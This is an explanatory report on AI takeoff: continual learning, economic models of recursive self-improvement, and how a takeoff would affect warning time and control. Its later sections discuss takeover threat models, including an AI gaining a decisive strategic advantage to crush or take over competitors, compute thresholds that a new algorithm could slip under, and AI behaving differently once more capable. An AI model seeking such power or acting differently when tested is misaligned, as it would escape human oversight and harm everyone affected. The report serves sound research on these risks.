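Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 tests in two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another. Each passage also needed its own questions and answers, which most workplace documents do not have. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell, though they did not collapse. The researchers had not included any protection against forgetting, so versions that do might perform better.

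They also tried the approach on visual puzzles, where a smaller model chose how to vary the examples and what training settings to use. Its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and none when the model only read the examples. But the researchers tested it on just eight puzzles, and had chosen ones that the model could solve with the best settings.

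### Self-distillation

A model often does a task well with a worked example in front of it and badly without one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to make a model its own teacher. The teacher sees a question *x* and an expert's answer *c*. The student, which is the same model, sees only the question and writes its own answer *y*. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by minimising the average over the student's answers of

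log [P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

The average reaches zero when the student has already learned the lesson, so that seeing the expert's answer would make no difference. In practice, measuring the gap in the opposite direction worked better.

The student trains on its own answers, so it changes less than it would by copying the expert's words. On a standard measure of how far a model's output has moved from where it started, the model trained by ordinary imitation scored 1.26 and the teacher scored 0.68.

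Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. They used indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, to test whether it could use the facts more widely.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
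|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating answers to questions about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the input | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did slightly worse than putting the right article in the model's input, so written notes remain a strong alternative when the model can find the right note.

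In a harder test, one model learned to answer science questions, use software tools and answer medical questions, one after the other. It kept each skill while learning the next, but a model trained by imitation quickly got worse at each skill once it moved on. Shenfeld and colleagues still found some loss of older abilities. Their method took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long.

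The method depends on how well a model learns in context. On the science questions, it did worse than imitation for a model with 3 billion parameters, but four points better for one with 7 billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion. Larger models might benefit more, but they would still need expert answers to learn from. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work.

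A test of a closely related method was less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees feedback, such as an error message, instead of an expert's answer. The paper reports that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting, based on training on one set of programming problems. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this method on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn, and compared it with GRPO, an established form of reinforcement learning that scores only whole answers.

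Self-distillation learned faster at first, raising accuracy on competition maths from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But after all four subjects, its maths accuracy had fallen back to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any of this training. A version whose teacher kept changing to follow the student fell almost to zero after the third subject. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

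Wang and colleagues trace the failures partly to a loop in which the teacher picks up the student's quirks and teaches them back. Because the student learns from every token, one answer can reinforce the same mistake many times. The worst losses were in subjects somewhat related to the new one, close enough for the training to affect but not to improve. Keeping the teacher fixed between occasional updates helped. In training on maths alone, the average score was 71.8% with this teacher, up from 65.3% with the fast-changing one. Wang and colleagues did not test the method that learns from expert answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues' result still stands, though it covers only three skills.

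### Parts that learn at different speeds

Another approach changes the network's design. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary Transformer as updating at two extreme speeds, with a working record that changes with every token and stored knowledge that never changes after training. The paper's design, called Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at different intervals. The fast blocks adapt quickly but hold what they learn only briefly, while the slow ones retain knowledge longer. If a fast block loses something important, a slower one may still have it and help restore it.

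Only a small share of the weights changes at a time, which limits the cost, and developers can start from a model they have already trained. Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google, report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. It is less clear how well the design would work over years, because lasting knowledge eventually has to reach the slowest block, and changing that block could overwrite old knowledge, as changing the weights does in an ordinary model.

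### What companies have released

In December 2025, Patel predicted that within a year labs would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. Start-ups have released products that partly fit this description, including Trajectory's platform, which retrains customers' models on feedback, and ScienceBuddy Preview, which PhAI Labs (2026) released in September for biomedical researchers.

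ScienceBuddy turns researchers' requests and corrections into practice tasks, which it uses in two loops. In the first, a second model proposes small changes to the main model's instructions and the software around it, and the system keeps the changes that do better in paired tests. In the second, reinforcement learning updates the main model. The company ran its own test on 895 tasks, starting from a small open model. The test had three rounds, each with 10 steps of changes to the instructions and 20 training updates. Because the updates happen in rounds, the process is closer to frequent retraining than to an employee remembering a correction from that morning.

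Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, still has a fixed training-data cutoff of June 2026, five months before its release. The cutoff suggests that everyday use does not continually add to the model's general knowledge, though the model could still keep notes about a user.

### Many steps or one breakthrough

Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from a few examples, but researchers are still improving how much models can read and how well they understand it. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years after the first releases. He agrees that a sudden, complete solution would give its owner a decisive lead, but he expects the first version to be limited. Rivals would use it, work out how it was done, then copy it and improve it slightly.

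Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that the problem might instead last until someone discovers "a magic trick", such as reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning. That example is a good precedent for a sudden advance, but not for a lasting lead. The commentary says it took about four months to get from knowing the idea worked to fully implementing it, and DeepSeek's open reasoning model appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

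In November 2026, MIT researchers described what might look like another such trick. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times. But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes the edit as fixing a known bug, so the small model may already have had much of that ability. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on people's earlier experiments.

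Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees with Patel mainly about timing. He gave human-like learning on the job a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, while Patel gave it the same chance by 2032. Kokotajlo expects AI programmers to speed up research so much that advances that seem years away will arrive within months. Yet his scenario also has many steps, with developers adding a round of training every week, then every day, and better methods gradually replacing a clumsy first attempt. Progress could therefore be gradual in Patel's sense and still take very little time.

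Greenblatt doubts that the solution will be both complete and efficient. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, compared with perhaps 3 × 10²³ for a human lifetime. An AI that learned as well as the best people from the same data and computation could fit about 3,300 lifetimes into one such run, and would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns this efficiently, so until then it must need either more data than people do or more computation for each lesson. Byrnes could accept this calculation, because he expects someone to find a learner that efficient.

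So far, the published record fits Patel's picture better. Shenfeld and colleagues say two other groups independently proposed self-distillation at about the same time, though one of those groups' papers shares an author with theirs. By July 2026, Wang and colleagues had shown problems with the method. By September, *iSDFT* (2026), which develops it further, cited two surveys of the field and several attempts to improve it. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted Nested Learning to images nine months after the original paper and limited the size of updates to keep learning stable.

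This is only moderate evidence for a gradual path. Academic researchers publish their methods, but a company that found a much better one might keep it secret. The main experiments also used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Greenblatt suspected that people had not tried more ambitious learning from everyday use because easier gains were available elsewhere, so progress might speed up once companies made it a priority.

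Rival AI companies remain close in capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, and Anthropic's own results showed one of Google's models ahead on one test. Patel notes that people expected earlier advantages, such as user engagement and synthetic data, to keep growing, yet competition has become fiercer. Continual learning could be different, because it would let companies learn much more from each user. A rival could copy the method, but could gain only part of the leader's experience by training on the answers of the leader's model.

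Even so, a short delay might not matter much. Suppose a rival starts four months late but has as many customers. A year after it starts, it has 12 months of experience and the leader has 16, a third more. That extra third would be worth even less if experience had diminishing returns. The leader's advantage would last if better AI attracted most of the customers, or if four months were a large part of the takeoff.

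### What pooled experience would add

Continual learning could speed up takeoff even if it arrived gradually, because copies of an AI can share what they learn. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gets 80,000 hours of experience. A hundred thousand copies of an AI working around the clock would get 2.4 million hours in a day, equal to 30 careers.

Merging all this into one model might lose some of it, and SEAL's results give a rough idea of how much. When the model learned each passage separately, its accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points, but when one model learned 200 passages together, it rose by 11. Zweiger and colleagues think that learning the different passages together probably caused interference. Most of the gain remained, but the combined run used five sets of notes per passage, which may have helped.

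Training on everything together also reduces the forgetting that comes from learning one thing after another. A laboratory could collect each day's work from all copies of its model, mix it with older material and retrain a central model overnight. It would have to test a new version every day, but what one copy learned would be available to the rest by the next morning. This would be frequent retraining rather than continual learning in the strict sense, which is a harder problem, and a laboratory could start before anyone had solved it.

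Pooling experience across copies gives an AI more data but does not reduce how much it needs. If learning a skill takes 10,000 examples, 10,000 copies that each see one example a day can collect them all in a day. The AI would seem to learn quickly, even though it still needed far more examples than a person.

Pooling helps much less with knowledge that only one organisation has. In Patel's example of the biologist, copies elsewhere would never see slides quite like hers, so an AI in her laboratory would have to learn from a few corrections. Greenblatt warns that learning from so little data might take a lot of computing power, which would limit how quickly even a very efficient learner could improve.

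## When the self-improvement loop speeds up or fades

When AI does AI research, more efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. The loop won't necessarily speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have studied which of these effects is stronger in other industries for decades, and in 2026 several groups applied their equations to AI.

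### The simplest loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a laboratory can do with a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for technological progress in 1995:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × L^λ / A^β. Doubling the effort L multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and doubling the efficiency A divides it by 2^β.

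Once AI does all the research, L doubles whenever A does, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. The loop fades if r is below 1.

In the simplest case, β is 1 and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace of software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate.

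| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 2.2 years | 17.6 years |

The evidence on scale-dependent improvements makes it plausible that half of past progress depended on growing computing power. If so, r would be only half as high with a fixed stock of chips. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and the loop would fade instead of speeding up.

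A fading loop can still start very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI has used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so this would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If λ is 0.6, 46 times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster. Everything in the table would then take a tenth as long, and even with r at 0.6 the thousandfold gain would take about 21 months. This calculation ignores the chips that the researchers would need for experiments.

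### What the estimates of r can support

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging them gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

These estimates have wide ranges, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values of r below 1. How fast progress accelerates also depends on more than r. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.5, r would still be 1.4, but progress would take about 31 months to become ten times faster. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Growth models usually assume λ is at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

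Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias r in either direction. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true r could be higher. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion.

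### When a scarce input stops the loop

The simplest loop contains no data. To add it, suppose that AI's useful ability, Y, depends equally on software and data, D:

Y = [½A^ρ + ½D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with σ at zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Coal and gas are close substitutes when an electricity company owns both kinds of power station and can easily switch between them. The table shows what happens if software becomes 1,000 times better while the data stay the same.

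| σ | Relation between software and data | Gain in useful ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | None |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2-fold |
| 1 | In between | 32-fold |
| 2 | Substitutes | 266-fold |

When σ is below 1, ability approaches a ceiling that only more data can raise. When it is above 1, data matter less and less as software improves, and the loop eventually regains its full strength.

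The case in between has no ceiling, but a shortage of data can still stop the acceleration. If data account for a share *w* of ability, doubling the software raises ability by a factor of only 2^(1−*w*), and the loop speeds up only if r × (1−*w*) is above 1. With r at 1.2, a data share of one-sixth cancels the acceleration. With a share of one-quarter, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. A takeoff could therefore lose speed even if Forethought is right that a shortage of data would not halt progress.

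The value of σ probably differs a lot between fields. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In maths and programming, however, AI can already generate its own training data. They think AI research is similar, because AI can quickly test whether a change helps. In biology, progress may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive experiments. By their account, a shortage of data is more likely to limit what AI can do in other fields than to stop the self-improvement loop inside an AI lab.

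Computing power and human labour could also be complements to software. Chan and colleagues say that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a limit on labour like the one on parallel computing. If people have to make a constant 10% of the decisions in a project, AI can speed it up at most tenfold, however good it is at the rest. Liang's model assumes that AI learns nothing during the task, and Liang identifies continual learning as the most likely way for the limit to fail. In a project of 5,000 decisions, a constant 10% would leave people with 500. If AI learned as it went, so that the chance of needing a person was inversely proportional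 to the number of decisions already made, people would make only about nine.

### The slower loop through the economy

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a second loop, in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue or the output of the whole economy. The added revenue or output pays for more data and chips, which make the next AI more capable.

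In their equations, the strength of a loop is the product of its links. Suppose 1% more capability brings 1% more revenue, the flow of new data rises in proportion to revenue, and 1% more data brings 0.5% more capability. The data loop then has a strength of 0.5. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, either loop would fade alone, but their strengths add up to 1.1, so together they would speed up progress. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the links.

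A takeoff that depends on real-world data could therefore still accelerate, but only at the speed of the slower loop, because customers have to adopt the AI and the company has to collect the data and train on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the research loop and leave them out of their calibration.

### Whether the research loop is strong enough yet

To find out whether the research loop already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

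- how much software improves for each proportional increase in research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

The loop is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1, because AI progress would then accelerate without more people or chips. Data affect capability in the fuller model, but the calibration holds data constant and assigns them no numerical value.

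They measure capability on Epoch AI's benchmark index. They set the first quantity to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third to 6.5, based on how the index has risen with computing power. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even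 fourfold is very likely too high, and research as a whole speeds up less than individual tasks because it also depends on computing power.

They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The first part depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Replacing their threefold annual gain with other rates gives different thresholds:

| Annual gain in software efficiency | Return to research effort | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
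|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1.7-fold (half of 3-fold progress, counted in doublings) | 0.5 | 31% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough under Ho's best guess, but that estimate is doubtful. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4% per point, below all three thresholds.

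The research loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow progress could accelerate while a lack of data holds back broad progress. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### More capable AI and cheaper AI

The simplest model of the self-improvement loop treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher, which implies that enough first-year computing students could do better research than the best scientist at OpenAI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this implication by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on them.

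AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If AI only became more efficient, it would finish its own tasks ever faster but still have to wait for people to do theirs. If it only became more capable, the same amount of AI labour would have to cover more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

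Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. By the paper's estimates, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The baseline for efficiency is a 2.5-fold gain a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the staff growth gives returns of 1.07.

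Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence.

| Returns to research | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion. The intervals are so wide that they allow almost any takeoff. In the simplest loop, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain would take about 38 years if r were 0.44 and about 8 months if it were 2.21.

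The comparison between the two kinds of returns is more reliable, because the uncertain growth of research staff affects both equally and so doesn't change which is lower. Efficiency returns were lower in 80% of simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Estimates of the rate vary widely. One based on the falling cost of running open models at a given score suggests 3.2-fold progress a year, which would give returns of about 1.36. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year, which would give returns of about 0.1.

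This model leaves out data and the computing power used in experiments, and it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. That assumption could be wrong when data is scarce, because AI may be unable to do even a five-minute task if it has never seen anything like it. Capability returns would then be lower than Tadepalli estimates, though the median estimate would have to halve before it fell below 1. A shortage of data seems less likely in AI research than in most other jobs, because a laboratory can record its own work.

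### How much AI research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

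OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, and the increase doesn't measure how much the AI programmers achieved. GPT-6 still could not complete some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Tadepalli's equations give a rough idea of what 26% might mean. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research can be at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as productive as with people alone. σ measures how easily progress on one task can replace progress on another.

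| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | Limit at Tadepalli's baseline (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | About 2,200-fold |

At 26%, the limit is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported. Some of the difference could come from AI's help with work that people still lead, and people often misjudge their own productivity. The limit rises much faster at high shares of automation, so a steady increase in automation could have a modest effect for some time and then a very large one. The share of code that AI writes is the wrong number to look up in this table, because writing code is only part of research.

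### How short each round can get

All these equations treat progress as continuous, but an improvement can't help with the next one until a laboratory has finished and deployed it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In the simplest loop with r above 1, efficiency reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects this to happen, and even as an idealisation it requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, growth can still accelerate enormously, but efficiency cannot become infinite by any date.

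This limit could matter early. If r is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 1.3 months, but large training runs can now take three months or more. To keep that pace, the laboratory would need more than one doubling from each run, shorter runs, or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but Ord thinks such quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

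He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI replaced people in each round, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once rounds couldn't get any shorter. Eventually growth would level off. Training data might limit it, since even a very intelligent AI could lack the information it needs to learn some skills.

It is hard to predict the rest of such a curve from its early part. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time even if the pattern continued. Ord shows that we cannot tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on what happens beyond the period measured. Fading is also hard to identify, since a few months of slower progress might mean that the loop was running down or that researchers were between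 two large improvements.

### Where a sudden gain in sample efficiency would enter

A more sample-efficient learner acts like a larger supply of data. If *s* is sample efficiency, *s* × D should replace D in the equation for ability. Suppose software and data are complements with σ at 0.5, and software is already 1,000 times better than at the start. Ability has then only doubled, and further ordinary software improvements add almost nothing. If someone finds a learner that needs a hundredth as much data, ability rises to about 180 times its starting level without any new data or chips.

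If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm would be easy to improve once it worked, β would be much lower for such a learner than for language models. Past estimates of r would no longer apply, because they come from existing kinds of AI. A research loop that had been fading could start to accelerate.

The equations can describe what would follow from a jump of a given size, but not when one will happen. Researchers fit them to trends made up of many improvements, and an elasticity gives the effect of a 1% change along the existing path. It doesn't show whether a very different algorithm exists or how hard it would be to find.

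Past breakthroughs are too rare to show how often to expect new ones. If the Transformer counts as the only comparable breakthrough between 2012 and 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from about one every 400 years to one every two years.

More research effort should make such a discovery likelier, but nobody knows by how much. If the chance were 2% a year now, and ten times the effort fit ten years of research into one, the chance would rise to about 18% a year. The increase would be smaller if the discovery depended on an unusual idea that AI researchers were unlikely to have.

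Cunningham and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, AI working to raise benchmark scores comes across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning after release, and narrow progress quickly becomes broad. In the second, AI is good at measurable improvements but poor at major breakthroughs, so the research loop could accelerate without ever producing an AI that learns other jobs from little data.

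## Timing, warning and control in the two cases

The speed of takeoff matters partly because people need time to notice problems with AI and fix them. If a new algorithm made takeoff sudden, people would get little warning, and many organisations might soon be able to build the same system. If takeoff spread gradually through the economy, people would have more warning and more chances to intervene. Forethought's two-stage takeoff would start inside a few laboratories and reach everyone else later, so it has features of both cases.

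Byrnes and Patel give similar dates for very different events. In June 2025 Byrnes guessed that his new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. In December 2025 Patel expected AGI in the next decade or two, or by about 2035 to 2045. The two-stage takeoff could start sooner, because it begins when AI can do AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that AI would be doing this research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

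| | Sudden (Byrnes) | Two-stage (Forethought) | Gradual (Patel, Reed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 5 to 25 years away (June 2025) | 60% or more by the end of 2028 (Clark's estimate for automated AI research, May 2026) | AGI in a decade or two (Patel, December 2025), after years of useful but limited AI |
| Length | 0 to 2 years | Perhaps three years from AI-human parity | Many years |
| Visible signs beforehand | Toy models and a few niche products | AI does more and more of the research, mostly out of public view | Sales, changing jobs and public failures |
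| Who could do it | One small group at first, then tens of thousands of organisations | A few companies with the best models and many chips | Companies with good models and access to other people's data |
| Dependence on large data centres | Almost none | High, to run millions of AI researchers | High, to train AI and run it across the economy |
| Chance to correct mistakes | Very small once the method works | Small inside the laboratory, larger during deployment | Large, if mistakes show up early |

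A gradual takeoff can start earlier than Byrnes's sudden one because it doesn't have to wait for someone to discover a new algorithm, which nobody can schedule. In the first years of a gradual takeoff, the kinds of AI that companies already sell would get better at one job after another. Suppose a gradual takeoff started in 2030 and lasted 15 years, while a sudden one started in 2044 and lasted one year. Both would end in 2045, but the gradual one would give people 14 more years to learn from increasingly capable AI.

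Byrnes doesn't think it matters much for today's decisions whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for things like infrastructure and climate change, and he thinks preparation for AI should start now in either case.

### Laws that count computation

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Such thresholds work reasonably well for language models, because few companies can afford such large training runs and governments can find the data centres. They would work badly for a brain-like algorithm that needed as little computation as Byrnes expects.

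| Estimate | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 33 times below | 330 times below |
| An early version needing 1,000 lifetimes (Greenblatt) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times above | 3 times above |

Lowering the thresholds far enough to cover Byrnes's system would be impractical, because it would also bring a great deal of ordinary research under the law. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected the price of a human lifetime's computation to fall from about $200,000 in 2025 to $30,000 in 2030. At those prices, training Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000 in 2025 and $2,000 in 2030.

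Byrnes therefore thinks that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. He is even more pessimistic about stopping the earlier research, in which people experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. He points out that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions.

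Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models could help the researchers trying to replace them. These researchers can say that they dislike language models too, and they often describe their work with words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

The thresholds would be more useful if Greenblatt is right that early versions would be inefficient, because both laws would then cover the first powerful system, though perhaps not for long. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed to train an equally capable system would fall below California's threshold after about 6 months and below the EU's after about 18. Those months could still matter a lot, because regulators would learn about the new method before thousands of organisations could use it.

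Byrnes's estimate could also be wrong because it counts arithmetic operations and leaves out how quickly a computer can move information between its parts. One commenter suggested that matching the brain on that measure might take 5,000 modern GPUs. This figure is poor evidence because it came from an AI model and the commenter had not checked it, but a requirement near that size would rule out most small groups.

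A software intelligence explosion would weaken these laws too, because developers could reach the same ability with smaller training runs. It would still need large data centres, but much of their computing power would go into running automated AI researchers, which doesn't count as training. Regulators would have to look at what a data centre was doing as well as the size of its largest training run.

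### Why there might be no deployment to learn from

Developers learn a lot from releasing language models, because customers find failures that the developers' own tests missed. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has released the new kind of AI, and perhaps before its developers have used it much themselves.

He gives several reasons. The AI would be too unimpressive to sell, except perhaps for a niche use such as robotics, until two years or less before superintelligence. Training would be cheap, so developers wouldn't need revenue to buy chips. Engineers would do better to spend their time on easy improvements than on preparing the current version for customers. Developers might also hesitate for safety reasons, or because an AI that worked like a human brain might be conscious. Even if they wanted to release it, they would need time to study it first.

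The point about revenue depends on his low estimate of the computation needed. A developer that needed thousands of chips would need investors or customers. If a large AI company made the discovery, it could add the new AI to products that millions of people already use.

Byrnes wants researchers to finish the safety work before the method looks important, since there may be no time afterwards. This work includes alignment (making an AI pursue the goals people intend) and developing secure ways to test dangerous systems. He thinks researchers can start by studying brains.

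Many others hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI would become useful for this too late, because by then it could build superintelligence more easily than it could solve alignment. In his view, superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while alignment requires foreseeing unfamiliar problems. He also thinks people would struggle to tell good alignment ideas from bad ones that sound impressive.

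Byrnes welcomes help from language models but expects them to remain ordinary research tools. That expectation was more plausible in June 2025 than it is now. Clark describes an experiment in which a team of Anthropic's AI agents beat a human-designed method on a problem in supervising AI. The experiment was small, and the result didn't yet carry over to a full-scale model, but it suggests that language models could do some of the preparation Byrnes wants.

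If the developers announced how the new AI worked, others would copy it and takeoff would speed up. But if they kept it secret, outside researchers couldn't assess the risks or help to reduce them.

#### Whether a few years of weaker AI would help

Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could use up the opportunities a dangerous AI might exploit to gain power, such as insecure computers and unclaimed profits. Byrnes replies that a more capable AI will find opportunities that a weaker one misses, so five years of mediocre AI might use up every opportunity that mediocre AI could find and still leave plenty for a superintelligence. Even if takeoff happened in several steps, he expects at least one to be large enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to crush or take over all its competitors.

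He may underestimate how much people could do in those years. Some defences, such as disconnecting important machines from the internet, don't require anyone to be as intelligent as the attacker. But people would have to put them in place before knowing exactly what they would be defending against.

#### Spending a lead on tests

A group with a large lead could use it for careful testing, though Byrnes expects this to gain only months. If training took as little compute as he thinks, the group could do a lot in that time. At two weeks and ten chips per training run, a group with 1,000 suitable chips could train about 1,300 versions in six months. It could try many ways of shaping the AI's goals and compare the results. The tests would be less useful if the AI behaved differently once it became more capable.

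Competition would make this harder. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. An obscure group might feel less pressure, since its rivals wouldn't know they had a reason to race it. But it couldn't be sure that no one else was about to make the same discovery.

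### What a gradual takeoff would reveal

If AI could improve only by working in hospitals, factories and offices, its progress would be hard to hide. Customers would see what it could do, and regulators could investigate accidents. Many mistakes would happen while AI still had limited responsibilities, so developers could fix them before it took on more.

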